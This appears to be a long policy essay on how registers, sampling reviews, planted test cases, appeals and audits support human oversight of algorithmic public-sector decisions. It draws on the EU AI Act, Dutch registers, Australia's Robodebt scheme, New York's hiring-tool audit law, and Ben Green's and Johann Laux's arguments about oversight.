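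### From an entry to a better decision

The best-supported benefit of public registration is that organisations have to find out which algorithms and AI systems they use. They must make an inventory before they can fill the register, according to a letter about the Dutch justice and asylum agencies from the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament. Many organisations evidently didn't have an inventory. In the Court of Audit's survey, a few were not sure whether they were using systems that the AI Act would ban. According to its letter on Officiële bekendmakingen, the education ministry expected its agencies to finish their inventories only at the end of 2025, three years after the register opened. It also warned that the number of algorithms might differ from its first estimate.

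An organisation can't train overseers for a system it has forgotten it uses, or check that system's logs, so every other measure depends on a good inventory. The inventory doesn't have to be public, though, because a confidential list for the supervisory authority would force the organisation to search for its systems just as thoroughly.

Publishing a register adds pressure to fill it. Members of the Dutch parliament could see how slowly the register was filling up and submitted several motions about it. In response, ministries promised to register the high-risk AI systems they use by the end of 2025. This is evidence that a public count helps politicians demand more entries, but it does not yet show that anyone has used an entry to question a decision.

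#### A name to call

The second step, naming a responsible person, helps oversight less than it appears to. The EU database will show who submitted the municipality's information, which may be someone in the legal department who has never seen a benefit claim. That person may not know how many scores the caseworkers override and may have no power to suspend the system. It would be more useful for the municipality to add the job title of the person who can switch off the fraud score, though the form does not require it.

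Even a badly chosen contact is somewhat useful, because it gives journalists someone to ask. Listing a contact also makes it a little harder for the municipality to say that the software company is responsible for everything.

#### Finding the other users

Registration may be most valuable when a system has gone wrong elsewhere. Suppose 40 municipalities use the same fraud score, and a court finds that it penalises people who have recently moved. Each municipality's entry links to the provider's entry, so a lawyer could find the other 39 in minutes. Without a register, she would have to send information requests to 342 municipalities in the Netherlands alone, and many people who had lost benefits in the meantime would not know they had grounds to appeal.

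The search depends on an accurate register. Municipalities that bought the system before the rules applied may wait until August 2030 to register it. If ten of them had not yet done so, the search would miss a quarter of the users.

#### Does anyone correct the system?

Poland's profiling of job seekers is the closest thing to a test of whether outside knowledge leads to change. The profiling ended after the Panoptykon Foundation had gone to court to get the scoring rules. This supports the idea that outsiders can stop a bad system once they know enough about it. It supports registration less clearly, because everyone knew that the system existed. The job seekers lacked the scoring rules, and the EU database would give them only a "basic and concise description" of the system's data and logic.

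Showing that registration itself improves decisions would require a case in which somebody read an entry, found a problem through it and got the system changed. The number of entries doesn't show this. The EU form might help a little, since providers must keep a system's status up to date, including whether it has been recalled or is no longer in service. But providers don't have to give the reason on the form, so a system withdrawn because it discriminated would look the same as one withdrawn because it had become too expensive.

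The Dutch deadlines might allow a rough comparison, because different agencies registered in different years. Researchers could check whether an agency reversed more decisions or changed more systems in the year after it published. The agencies differ in many other ways, so the result would be suggestive at best. Registration may also have an effect before publication. An official who has to write "nationality" in a public form might remove that input first, which would improve the system without a scandal or a visible correction.

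### Cost, secrecy and entries nobody reads

The Dutch government told parliament, in an answer published on Officiële bekendmakingen, that progress is slow because finding, assessing and registering AI systems takes time and capacity. This is a fair point. If this work took 40 hours (an invented figure) for each of the Tax Administration's 84 algorithms, it would take 3,360 hours in total, or about two full-time employees for a year. A small municipality might have to take the time for this work from the people who check files.

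However, most of that time goes into finding and assessing the systems, which an organisation should do anyway. The EU form takes little extra work, because two of its five fields summarise documents that the law already requires and the other three are names and a link. The objection about time is stronger for the Dutch category of "other algorithms", which accounts for over half of the entries. The government says that an organisation need not register an experiment without any impact on citizens or businesses, or a system whose impact is mainly indirect. It would be sensible to complete the entries for the 653 impactful algorithms and add the impactful ones that are missing before describing more of the rest.

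#### Secrecy

Publishing the exact rules of a fraud score could help fraudsters avoid it. A claimant who knew that seven adults at one address trigger a high score could register only six. But an authority can publish that a system exists, what it is for, and how people oversee it without publishing its thresholds. The legal text takes this approach for benefits but allows more secrecy for policing and migration, where the public can't even find out from the database that an authority uses a particular high-risk system.

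That exception covers some of the heaviest users of AI. In the Court of Audit's survey, the Dutch police reported 23 AI systems in use, more than any other organisation. Not all of them will be high-risk; one helps people report internet fraud. But any that are high-risk law enforcement systems will go into the closed section, which journalists cannot see and which contains few details even for the authorities that can. Publishing only the number of systems each police force uses and their general purpose would reveal very little to criminals.

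#### Labels that avoid the register

The Court of Audit warned that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk, because they then escape the AI Act's strict requirements for high-risk systems. The organisations considered 30 of the 433 systems high-risk, and nobody checked those judgments. The EU database offers some protection because it includes systems that providers consider exempt, so outsiders can at least see the claim. It would offer more protection if the amendment had not removed the explanation.

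The Dutch register also covers "impactful algorithms", so it matters less whether a system is classified as high-risk AI. If the benefits office argued that its fraud score was not high-risk AI, or not AI at all, it would still be expected to describe the score in the register.

#### Readers

The last objection is that hardly anyone will read the entries. Dutch senators doubted that citizens would find the register and asked whether the government planned a public campaign. Professional readers may be scarce too. The *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) found that council members doubted whether they knew enough about AI, and that only a few local audit institutions carried out even sporadic research into it. The municipal organisations had limited oversight of their own AI systems.

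A register can be useful with few readers, as long as they include someone like Panoptykon. One journalist who compares 40 entries may achieve more than 4,000 residents who each glance at one. But this work needs funding, and a country that funds a register without funding local auditors will mostly get more entries without much more scrutiny. An entry may also reassure people who should be worried, because a system on an official website looks as if an official has checked it.

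From December 2027, the benefits office will have to tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system on them, and it could print the link to the register entry in the same letter. A claimant whose payment has just stopped has a good reason to read the entry, even though few people browse government databases.

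## Does review after the decision catch and correct errors?

The benefits office may already have stopped a claimant's payment by the time she looks up the register entry. If that decision was wrong, only a later review can correct it. The AI Act places no general duty on deployers to recheck decisions, so the office must decide which files to reopen and how many.

Such review takes four main forms, which differ mostly in who chooses the cases.

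| Form | Who chooses the cases | What the office can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Internal sampling | The office, at random | Roughly how often decisions are wrong |
| Seeded test cases | The office, which plants cases with known answers | How many errors its staff notice |
| Appeals | The people who object | Which of the challenged decisions were wrong |
| Audits and inquiries | An outside auditor, court or commission | Whether the system or the rules behind it are faulty |

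The EDPS points out that sampling comes too late to prevent harm, and this is usually also true of appeals and inquiries. For example, a claimant may already have lost her flat by the time she gets her money back.

### How many files to recheck

Suppose a share p of the office's decisions is wrong, and a senior caseworker rechecks n randomly chosen files. She recognises a wrong decision with probability s, her own catch rate. Each file then has a chance of p × s of revealing an error, and the chance that she finds at least one is:

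1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

The table shows the results if 1% of decisions are wrong.

| Files rechecked | Perfect reviewer (s = 1) | Reviewer who recognises half the errors (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% |
| 600 | 99.8% | 95% |

An office that assumed its reviewer was perfect might have her check only 300 files, when she needs to check about 600. If she caught only 40% of wrong outputs, as Overseer A did, she would need to check about 750. At 25 minutes per file, checking 600 files would take one person nearly eight weeks.

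The formula also assumes that all errors are equally easy to spot. A larger sample won't help catch a payslip forged so well that nobody could tell it was fake. As with any second reviewer, the office should at first hide the score and the colleague's decision from the reviewer.

#### What one error shows

Finding an error proves that the office makes errors, but it doesn't establish how many. If a reviewer who catches every error finds one in 300 files, the estimated error rate is 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01% to 1.8%. For an office that decides 79,000 files a year, that could mean anywhere from about seven wrong decisions to more than 1,400. If the reviewer instead catches only half the errors, both figures double.

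Finding no errors is not especially reassuring either. If 1% of all files contained an error, a reviewer who caught every error she saw would still find none in a sample of 300 about one time in 20. To estimate an error rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point, she would have to recheck around 1,500 files.

#### Why small groups need their own sample

Suppose 3% of claimants live in shelters, and the office gets 10% of their cases wrong but only 0.7% of everyone else's. The overall error rate is still about 1%. A random sample of 300 files would contain about nine from people in shelters, and a reviewer who recognises half the errors she sees would have only a 37% chance of finding an error among those nine. For a 95% chance, she would need to review 59 files from this group.

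The office should therefore sample the group separately and weight the results when it combines them. Suppose she finds 3 errors in the 59 shelter files and 1 in 300 other files. Adding them up gives 4 in 359, or 1.1%, for the office as a whole, whereas weighting each group by its share of claimants gives about 0.5%. Allowing for the half of errors she misses raises the weighted figure to roughly 1%.

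The EDPS recommends reviewing representative samples of files that can reveal differences between groups, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also says organisations should be open about how they choose the files and should use the findings in training and system updates.

### Test cases with known answers

The office can't learn the reviewer's catch rate from ordinary files, because nobody knows how many errors she missed. It can measure that rate by planting files with known errors. Suppose it mixes 40 of them into her 300 ordinary files and she catches 22, or 55%. If she also finds two real errors among the 300, the best estimate of the error rate in those files is about 1.2%, rather than the 0.7% she found.

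*One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces this idea back to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Airports now use it on a large scale under the name Threat Image Projection (TIP). *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, describes how it works.

1. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item to the image of a real passenger's bag. This happens with 1–4% of bags.
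2. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button.
3. The system immediately tells her whether the image contained a fictional item. If it did, she examines the bag again without it.
4. The system records each hit and miss. In the EU, screeners whose hit rate is too low must do extra training.

TIP is meant to improve detection as well as measure it. Real bombs are extremely rare in luggage, and people are worse at finding things they hardly ever see. With fictional bombs, screeners see the target more often, and the feedback may keep screeners motivated.

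#### Does a good score mean good detection?

Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million TIP images that 728 screeners had seen at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners with higher TIP hit rates also did better in the covert tests. A screener whose hit rate was one standard deviation above average had almost 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item, which corresponds to a success rate of about 85%, compared with the average of 79%.

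This is good evidence that planted cases measure a real skill, but screeners found fictional items more often than real ones, so someone with a 90% hit rate in TIP probably finds fewer than 90% of real weapons. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which screeners thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic. Hit rates at the airport rose over the four years, but the screeners may have become better at their job or just more familiar with the pictures.

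The study cannot show whether TIP improves detection, because it had no comparison group that worked without TIP. It also lacked usable data on false alarms. A screener who pressed the button for every bag would have had a perfect hit rate, so the benefits office should also plant files with correct scores.

#### How many test cases are enough?

Scores based on a few planted cases are partly luck. Researchers measure this with reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. Buser and colleagues found that, if the images were hard enough, about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough comparison of groups. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual. Reaching 0.8 took 214 images per screener on average, and 324 in the last half-year, when most screeners scored so highly that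 it was hard to tell them apart.

If the benefits office planted errors in 2% of a caseworker's 30 daily files, she would need over a year and a half to see 214 of them. All 12 caseworkers together would see that many in about six weeks, so the office could learn about the team much sooner than about any one caseworker. The airport's numbers won't transfer exactly to benefit claims, but they are a good reason not to discipline someone for missing three planted errors out of five.

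Team results can also help test the effects of working conditions. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study of TIP data in which screeners' hit rate fell by 2% after ten minutes when the workload was high, then fell faster as the shift went on. The office could compare how many planted errors its caseworkers catch on days with 30 files and days with 40.

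#### Reliance drills

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose drills that test whether people can recognise mistakes in AI-generated advice. They regard a person as over-reliant if she trusts the advice when she would have decided better alone. They discuss the benefits and risks of such drills for healthcare professionals and argue that the drills should become a standard part of risk management. They did not run a trial to measure whether the drills reduce mistakes.

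The drills can cause harm if someone acts on the false advice. An airport screener who misses a fictional gun lets nothing dangerous through, but a doctor who accepts a planted recommendation might prescribe the wrong drug. The benefits office would have to use copies of closed files and make sure its software never sends letters based on those copies.

People may also learn to look for the test rather than the threat. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fictional item, so they consider covert tests with real objects necessary as well. The nearest equivalent for the benefits office is rechecking real files.

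### Appeals and the right to an explanation

Appeals can reveal errors that a reviewer would never find in the file. For example, a claimant knows that her address is a shelter, even if the file doesn't record it. But she has to know that her address affected the decision before she can point out the error.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects or a similarly significant effect on them, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

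The right does not cover critical infrastructure, and EU or national law can restrict it. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. In practice, people will be able to rely on it from December 2027.

An explanation is more useful when it gives the claimant something specific to dispute. "Our system flagged a risk and a caseworker reviewed your file" mentions the system's role but gives her nothing to dispute. If the office instead wrote that her score was 91 mainly because seven unrelated adults share her address, she could send a letter from the shelter where she lives. The office can write the second version only if it still has the log. The Court of Justice took a similar view of automated decisions under the GDPR in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation.

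Article 86 does not oblige the office to reconsider its decision. A claimant who now understands it still has to use the ordinary appeal procedure, with its own deadlines.

#### What reversal rates can and cannot show

American health insurance shows how misleading appeal figures can be. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025), by the health policy organisation KFF, covers private insurers' decisions, made with or without AI, on whether to approve a treatment in advance. In 2023, the insurers wholly or partly denied 3.2 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these denials, and insurers partly or fully overturned 81.7% of those they reconsidered.

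Of all denials, 11.7% were appealed, and 81.7% of those were overturned, so the overturned denials were about 10% of the total. The error rate for all denials was about 10% if all the others were right, and about 82% if the denials that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones. The appeal figures cannot show where in this range the true rate lies.

As with the benefits office's stopped payments, rechecking a random sample of the denials that were not appealed would narrow the range. If 20% of those denials were wrong, the overall error rate would be about 27%, assuming that every overturned denial was also wrong. But some overturned denials may have been reasonable when they were made, if the doctor only sent the decisive document with the appeal.

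Even a successful appeal may help only the person who brought it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, claimants won their cases, but the authorities kept using the same method on everyone else.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an automated Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It used a fixed calculation rather than AI, and the calculation was simple enough to check by hand. Australia already had most of the institutions that should catch errors in such a scheme, including internal review, an independent tribunal and an ombudsman.

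#### How averaging created debts

Welfare recipients reported their earnings every two weeks, but the tax office held only annual figures. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services compared the two.

1. It took a person's annual income from employment and spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year.
2. It subtracted the income that the person had reported for a given fortnight from this average.
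3. If the average was higher, it inferred that the person had under-reported and invited them to prove otherwise.
4. If they did not, it demanded repayment of the benefits for that fortnight that it attributed to the missing income.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then lost her job, claimed benefits for the other 13 and correctly reported no income. Her annual income was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation would make it look as if she had hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits.

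This situation was not unusual. An Austaxpolicy article by an expert who reported to the later inquiry explains that averaging assumes stable earnings over the whole year. Stable earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and particularly for students, because the academic year does not match the tax year.

Before Robodebt, the department's data matching flagged about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated roughly 20,000 of them. Under Robodebt, recipients had to supply the evidence that officials had previously looked for. Some of the debts went back to 2010, and people had to find payslips from jobs they had left years before.

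#### Targets

According to The New Daily's *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul* (2022), a former general manager testified that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the government's budget targets required more interventions. YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme* quotes a contractor who said compliance officers had to finish three reviews a day and 15 a week. She said managers compared people's numbers at daily meetings. The department denied that staff had to finish a prescribed number.

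Whichever account of the daily quota is right, the budget already included the expected savings. A reviewer who found the method wrong would have put those savings in doubt, as well as the debt she was reviewing.

#### Five reviews before the scheme ended

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, reviewed the scheme in 2014, before it started, and advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that a cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that an official at Human Services had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while the proposal was being prepared.

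After public criticism in late 2016, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. In April 2017 he concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it resumed after a pause. But the commission found that another official had intentionally misled him. At a meeting in January, she had not mentioned the 2014 advice.

In 2017 the minister also commissioned an investigation by the consultancy PwC. The New Daily's *Robodebt rushed royal commission hears* (2023) reports that PwC never handed over a written report, although it had almost finished drafting its findings.

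Also in 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace a department's decision with its own, began to rule against the scheme. Tribunal member Terry Carney decided that the department could not enforce debts based on averaging, and other members later made similar decisions. The department accepted the outcome for the people concerned but kept using averaging for everyone else. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted that she had never read a significant tribunal ruling against the scheme.

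Because the department did not appeal, the rulings did not become public. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that the cases would have become public at the tribunal's second level. As the losing side, the department could decide whether they got there. So a claimant's lawyer could not easily learn that others had already won with the same argument.

The fifth review was the first to get the error corrected. After a legal challenge in the Federal Court, the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaging, cancelled existing ones and promised repayments. By then it had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt inquiry probes department role* (2022).

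#### What the Royal Commission found

A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the method had been flawed from the outset, broke the rules for calculating income and often gave inaccurate results. It called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission heard 115 witnesses and received over 958,000 documents from the government, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), a reprint of the preface.

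The commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In 2026, the anti-corruption body found serious corrupt conduct by the two officials mentioned above and none by the other four. It did not refer the two officials to prosecutors, because key admissions from its investigation were inadmissible in criminal proceedings.

Better sampling alone would not have stopped Robodebt. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the debts were wrong and a reviewer could recognise 90% of these by comparing them with payslips. Checking 20 files, she would almost certainly have found at least one error. But if her job was only to check whether colleagues had calculated average income correctly, she would have missed this mistake however many files she checked. A reviewer therefore has to check whether the person owes the money, not just whether the office followed its own procedure.

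### Audits of hiring tools in New York

Robodebt's outside reviewers depended on officials for information and on the government to act. New York City tried a different approach with hiring software, requiring regular audits that employers must publish.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, prohibits employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit on their website and notify candidates or employees (*Designing for Ethical AI*, 2026). Fines start at $500.

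The auditor calculates a group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law doesn't require an employer to act on a low ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help someone who sued for discrimination.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules let auditors decide much for themselves, including how they access the algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. Two audits that report the same ratio may therefore have used quite different checks.

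#### Few audits, and no way to count the missing ones

According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Groves and colleagues found only 19 published audits linked to the law in its first six months. Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers in a larger study, *Null Compliance* (2024). The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

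These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and employers largely decide whether the law covers them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore argue that its recruiters make the decision and that it needs no audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without an audit broke the law or did not need one.

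Nearly all the audits the researchers found reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

#### The comptroller's check

In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), New York's state comptroller examined how New York City enforced the law. The city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. If all 17 were real, the agency had caught about 6% of them.

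The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. Most of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about such tools never reached the agency. The small number of complaints was therefore weak evidence that employers were complying, especially as applicants who receive no notice may not know they have anything to complain about.

A bias audit can show that a tool selects fewer women, but it does not test human oversight, such as whether a recruiter would notice a wrong score. The EDPS recommends that regular external audits examine how far people depend on the system, whether they should judge a case before they see its output, and whether they have enough time. Auditors should also look at training and at whether staff feel free to disagree. Auditors need access to do this, which Eticas lacked when it audited VioGén.

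### From one finding to a correction

An appeal can correct one decision without correcting the error that caused it. Suppose a claimant in the benefits office appeals and proves that her address is a shelter. The office pays her and closes the file, but everyone else in the shelter still has a high score, and next week another caseworker stops another resident's payment for the same reason.

#### Reopening similar cases

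The office should first search its decision records for other payments it stopped because of a shared address, then reopen all of those cases, including those of people who never appealed. Australia did this with the averaged debts, but only after years of individual rulings. The office should also stop collecting money while it reviews a disputed case, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended for Australia's welfare agency.

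Someone senior has to know about the ruling before any of this can happen. The Royal Commission recommended a system to alert senior officials to significant tribunal cases, and it recommended publishing important first-level decisions. It also wanted departments to have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman with investigations, and independent experts to have access to the rules behind automated decisions. According to Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt, the government accepted all 56 recommendations at least in principle.

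The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined how four federal agencies used tribunal outcomes. Only two had an agency-wide plan for learning from them, and none had published one. The agencies often left the cases to their legal teams and made little use of those that ended in a settlement. This is a serious gap because an agency that settles every weak case may have no tribunal losses to learn from. The Ombudsman recommended quarterly reports to senior executives on how often the tribunal overturned decisions, what the cases had in common and how many ended in a settlement.

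According to the report's postscript, a tribunal decision in August 2024 cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services recalculated certain debts. In October, the department announced that it would review the debts according to its own interpretation of the law. The Federal Court had said in the Robodebt case that a department that disagrees with a tribunal should appeal so that a court can settle the question.

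#### Changing the system or retraining staff

Next, the office has to find out why the error occurred. If the system flags every shared address as suspicious, the office should tell the provider and have caseworkers ignore this warning for known shelters until there is a new version. Before using the new version, the office should test it on old files, including both correctly and incorrectly scored ones, since a repair can introduce other errors.

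Retraining caseworkers is the quickest response, but it is a poor substitute for repairing the system. Suppose the fault will produce another 100 wrong scores this year and caseworkers catch 40% of them. If a course raises their catch rate to 60%, they will still miss 40. If the provider instead repairs the system so that it produces only 10 wrong scores, caseworkers will miss 6 without the course.

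Retraining makes more sense if the score was reasonable and the caseworker missed something in the file. The reopened cases are then good material for practice. If she missed it because she had too little time, the office should reduce her caseload instead.

Some weeks later, the office should draw a new sample from the group that the error affected, again about 59 files for people in shelters. When it grants the appeal, the office should name the person responsible for this check and set a date for it, because once the claimant has her money, nobody outside the office is likely to ask about the others in the group.

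## Do these duties protect people or excuse bad systems?

The benefits office could train its caseworkers, log their decisions and recheck a sample of files, and still stop payments to honest claimants. Some people who accept this want lawmakers to stop relying on human oversight, while others want to design it around people's weaknesses. Many companies want fewer duties for deployers, or want providers to carry most of them.

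### Green's case against human oversight policies

The best-known criticism is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on algorithms in the public sector. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. His argument has five steps.

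1. Governments allow risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees the decisions.
2. People can't reliably notice and correct an algorithm's errors and biases.
3. The condition therefore leaves much of the risk in place.
4. It nevertheless reassures officials and the public, so agencies adopt systems that they should have repaired or rejected.
5. When a system does harm, agency leaders and vendors can blame the person who was supposed to oversee it.

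Green uses "human oversight" to mean human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output, such as when a caseworker sees a score on her screen. His argument therefore has much less force against public registration or reviewing a sample of closed files.

Green has a good deal of evidence for the second step, which is an empirical claim. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges made the opposite mistake, often overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial. They were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

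But Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, so it is too strong to say that people cannot oversee algorithms effectively. His argument depends only on the weaker claim that nobody should assume they can, which the experiments with radiologists and trained physicians support. Oversight may also get worse over time. The World Economic Forum's *The Oversight Paradox* (2026) argues that overseers stay competent through practice, and that AI now does the work that gave them this practice.

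Green also offers a theoretical reason. Agencies buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making a prediction. The difficulty is real, but Green's argument leaves out information that staff have and the system lacks. A caseworker who recognises the address of a shelter, for example, can help by spotting some of the exceptions, even if she doesn't predict better than the score on average.

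#### The steps about reassurance and blame

The fourth step has the weakest support, because it depends on what agencies would have done without an oversight requirement. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, but allowed judges to use it in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score.

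Green finds a contradiction here, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use a score that may not change any. The case shows that a court used human discretion to justify a tool it did not fully trust, but not that the court would otherwise have banned COMPAS.

Johann Laux, a legal scholar, cites more direct evidence that human oversight reassures people. Aoki (2021) found that people initially trust an AI system more if they hear that a human is in the loop. Still, public trust is only one influence on an agency's decision to adopt a system.

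Green's example of the fifth step is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed the police officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers may well have been careless, but they had not chosen to use a system with that error rate. The case fits the moral crumple zone that Elish describes, but one case cannot show how often leaders shift blame this way.

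Green also objects to some uses of AI however well people oversee them. He thinks police facial recognition, for example, is unjust even when it is accurate. Better oversight would then make matters worse by making the system harder to oppose. Measuring how often overseers catch errors can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what the state should be allowed to do.

### Proof before use

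Green proposes "institutional oversight", under which an agency must justify its plan in writing and then get public approval, which could come from an elected body. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, for example, city departments have needed the council's permission for surveillance technology since 2018. Green does not want to remove people from decisions or ban all algorithms.

In its report, the agency would have to show that the use doesn't cross a red line and that an algorithm suits the decision, given how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

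| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or solely the algorithm | A human alone, unless tests show that the algorithm helps |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | A human alone, unless tests show that the algorithm helps | A human alone |

The benefits office might use the software to compare a claimant's declared income with her tax record, which needs little discretion, but not to decide whether she has cooperated "sufficiently", which needs much more.

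The agency would also have to test whether people can oversee the algorithm. Green suggests laboratory experiments with laypeople, which are quick and cheap, followed by experiments with the professionals who will use the system. The agency would start using the algorithm only if the results were good, and would continue to monitor the overseers. This is far more than the AI Act's impact assessment requires.

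#### What a small office could prove

Suppose the 12 caseworkers in the benefits office each decide 40 old files, ten of which have wrong scores. If they perform like Overseer A, they catch 48 of the 120 wrong scores and mistakenly override 12 of the 360 correct ones. In live work, where one score in ten is wrong, they would prevent a net total of about 10 wrong decisions per 1,000 files. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 more wrong decisions to 29 fewer, so the office would not have proved that its oversight helps.

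If the caseworkers perform like Overseer B, they catch 12 wrong scores and override 24 correct ones. The interval would then run from about 26 to 74 additional wrong decisions per 1,000, which is clear evidence of harm. A small test can expose bad oversight much more easily than it can confirm a slight benefit. To confirm a benefit at Overseer A's rates, each caseworker would have to decide more than 140 files, which is nearly five days' work. Even this is optimistic, because it treats decisions as independent and ignores that people may be more suspicious during a test.

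Who bears the burden of proof therefore matters. Green would put it on the agency, presuming that oversight doesn't work until there is evidence that it does. An office with Overseer A would fail this standard after the small test, even though she reduces errors. If critics had to prove harm instead, an office could protect itself by never testing its overseers.

Keeping a system switched off can also do harm. In the Swedish screening trial, AI-supported reading found more cancers than standard reading, so some patients could have missed an early diagnosis if its use had been long delayed. Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still pursue other reforms. That is true, but those reforms may not be ready or may not work as well.

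A reasonable compromise would be to require everyone to run the small test and to refuse permission if the result is clearly bad. The agency should have to provide stronger evidence where a wrong decision is hard to reverse. Several municipalities could share the cost of a larger test, as long as each also checked its own caseworkers, who may have less time per file.

### Designing for overseers who may fail

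Laux accepts that overseers can be incompetent or have bad incentives. His answer is "institutionalised distrust", an idea from democratic theory. Citizens can trust a democracy partly because it subjects its officials to elections, courts and other checks instead of simply trusting them. Laux derives six principles from this and applies them to people who influence a decision as well as to those who correct it later.

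| Principle | What it could change in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Justification | The office explains why it uses the score and tests whether its caseworkers catch errors |
| Periodic mandates | It changes its outside auditor every few years |
| Collective decisions | Three people decide whether to stop a payment in a disputed case |
| Limited competence | No single supervisory body has a monopoly on checking the office |
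| Justiciability and accountability | Claimants can appeal, and overseers can be liable for intentional or negligent failures |
| Transparency | The office publishes how caseworkers review scores and how they did in tests |

"Competence" in the fourth row means legal powers, not skill. Laux proposes that several bodies with similar technical expertise should be able to check one another. A small municipality couldn't create such bodies itself, so the state would have to do it.

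Laux wants three people rather than two because a pair is almost always too small to benefit from combining judgments. In the earlier example, too, sending disagreements to a third reviewer left the fewest wrong decisions. Laux warns that groups can also amplify their members' errors, so it matters how they reach a decision.

The principles can work against each other. If the office replaces its auditor every three years, the auditor has less reason to please the office in the hope of another contract, but also less time to learn how the fraud score works. Holding a caseworker liable might make her more careful, but it could also punish her for a caseload that her manager set.

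Laux thinks his principles will improve incentives but is less sure that they will improve competence. The principles rest on political theory, and he does not report testing them all together. Some parts have independent support, such as the simulator studies in which people held accountable for accuracy made fewer errors.

Like Green, Laux favours testing overseers where there is a workable benchmark, and he wants standards to require organisations to disclose how their overseers perform. But he warns that a written justification can give an illusion of certainty when people disagree about what a fair decision is.

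### What do the duties cost?

Critics of the regulatory burden also doubt that complying with these duties proves much, but they want organisations to have less to do, whereas Green wants agencies to do more before they use a system. The critics have a fair point about small organisations. A municipality with 12 caseworkers needs someone who understands the law, just as one with 200 does, but it has to spread the cost over far fewer people.

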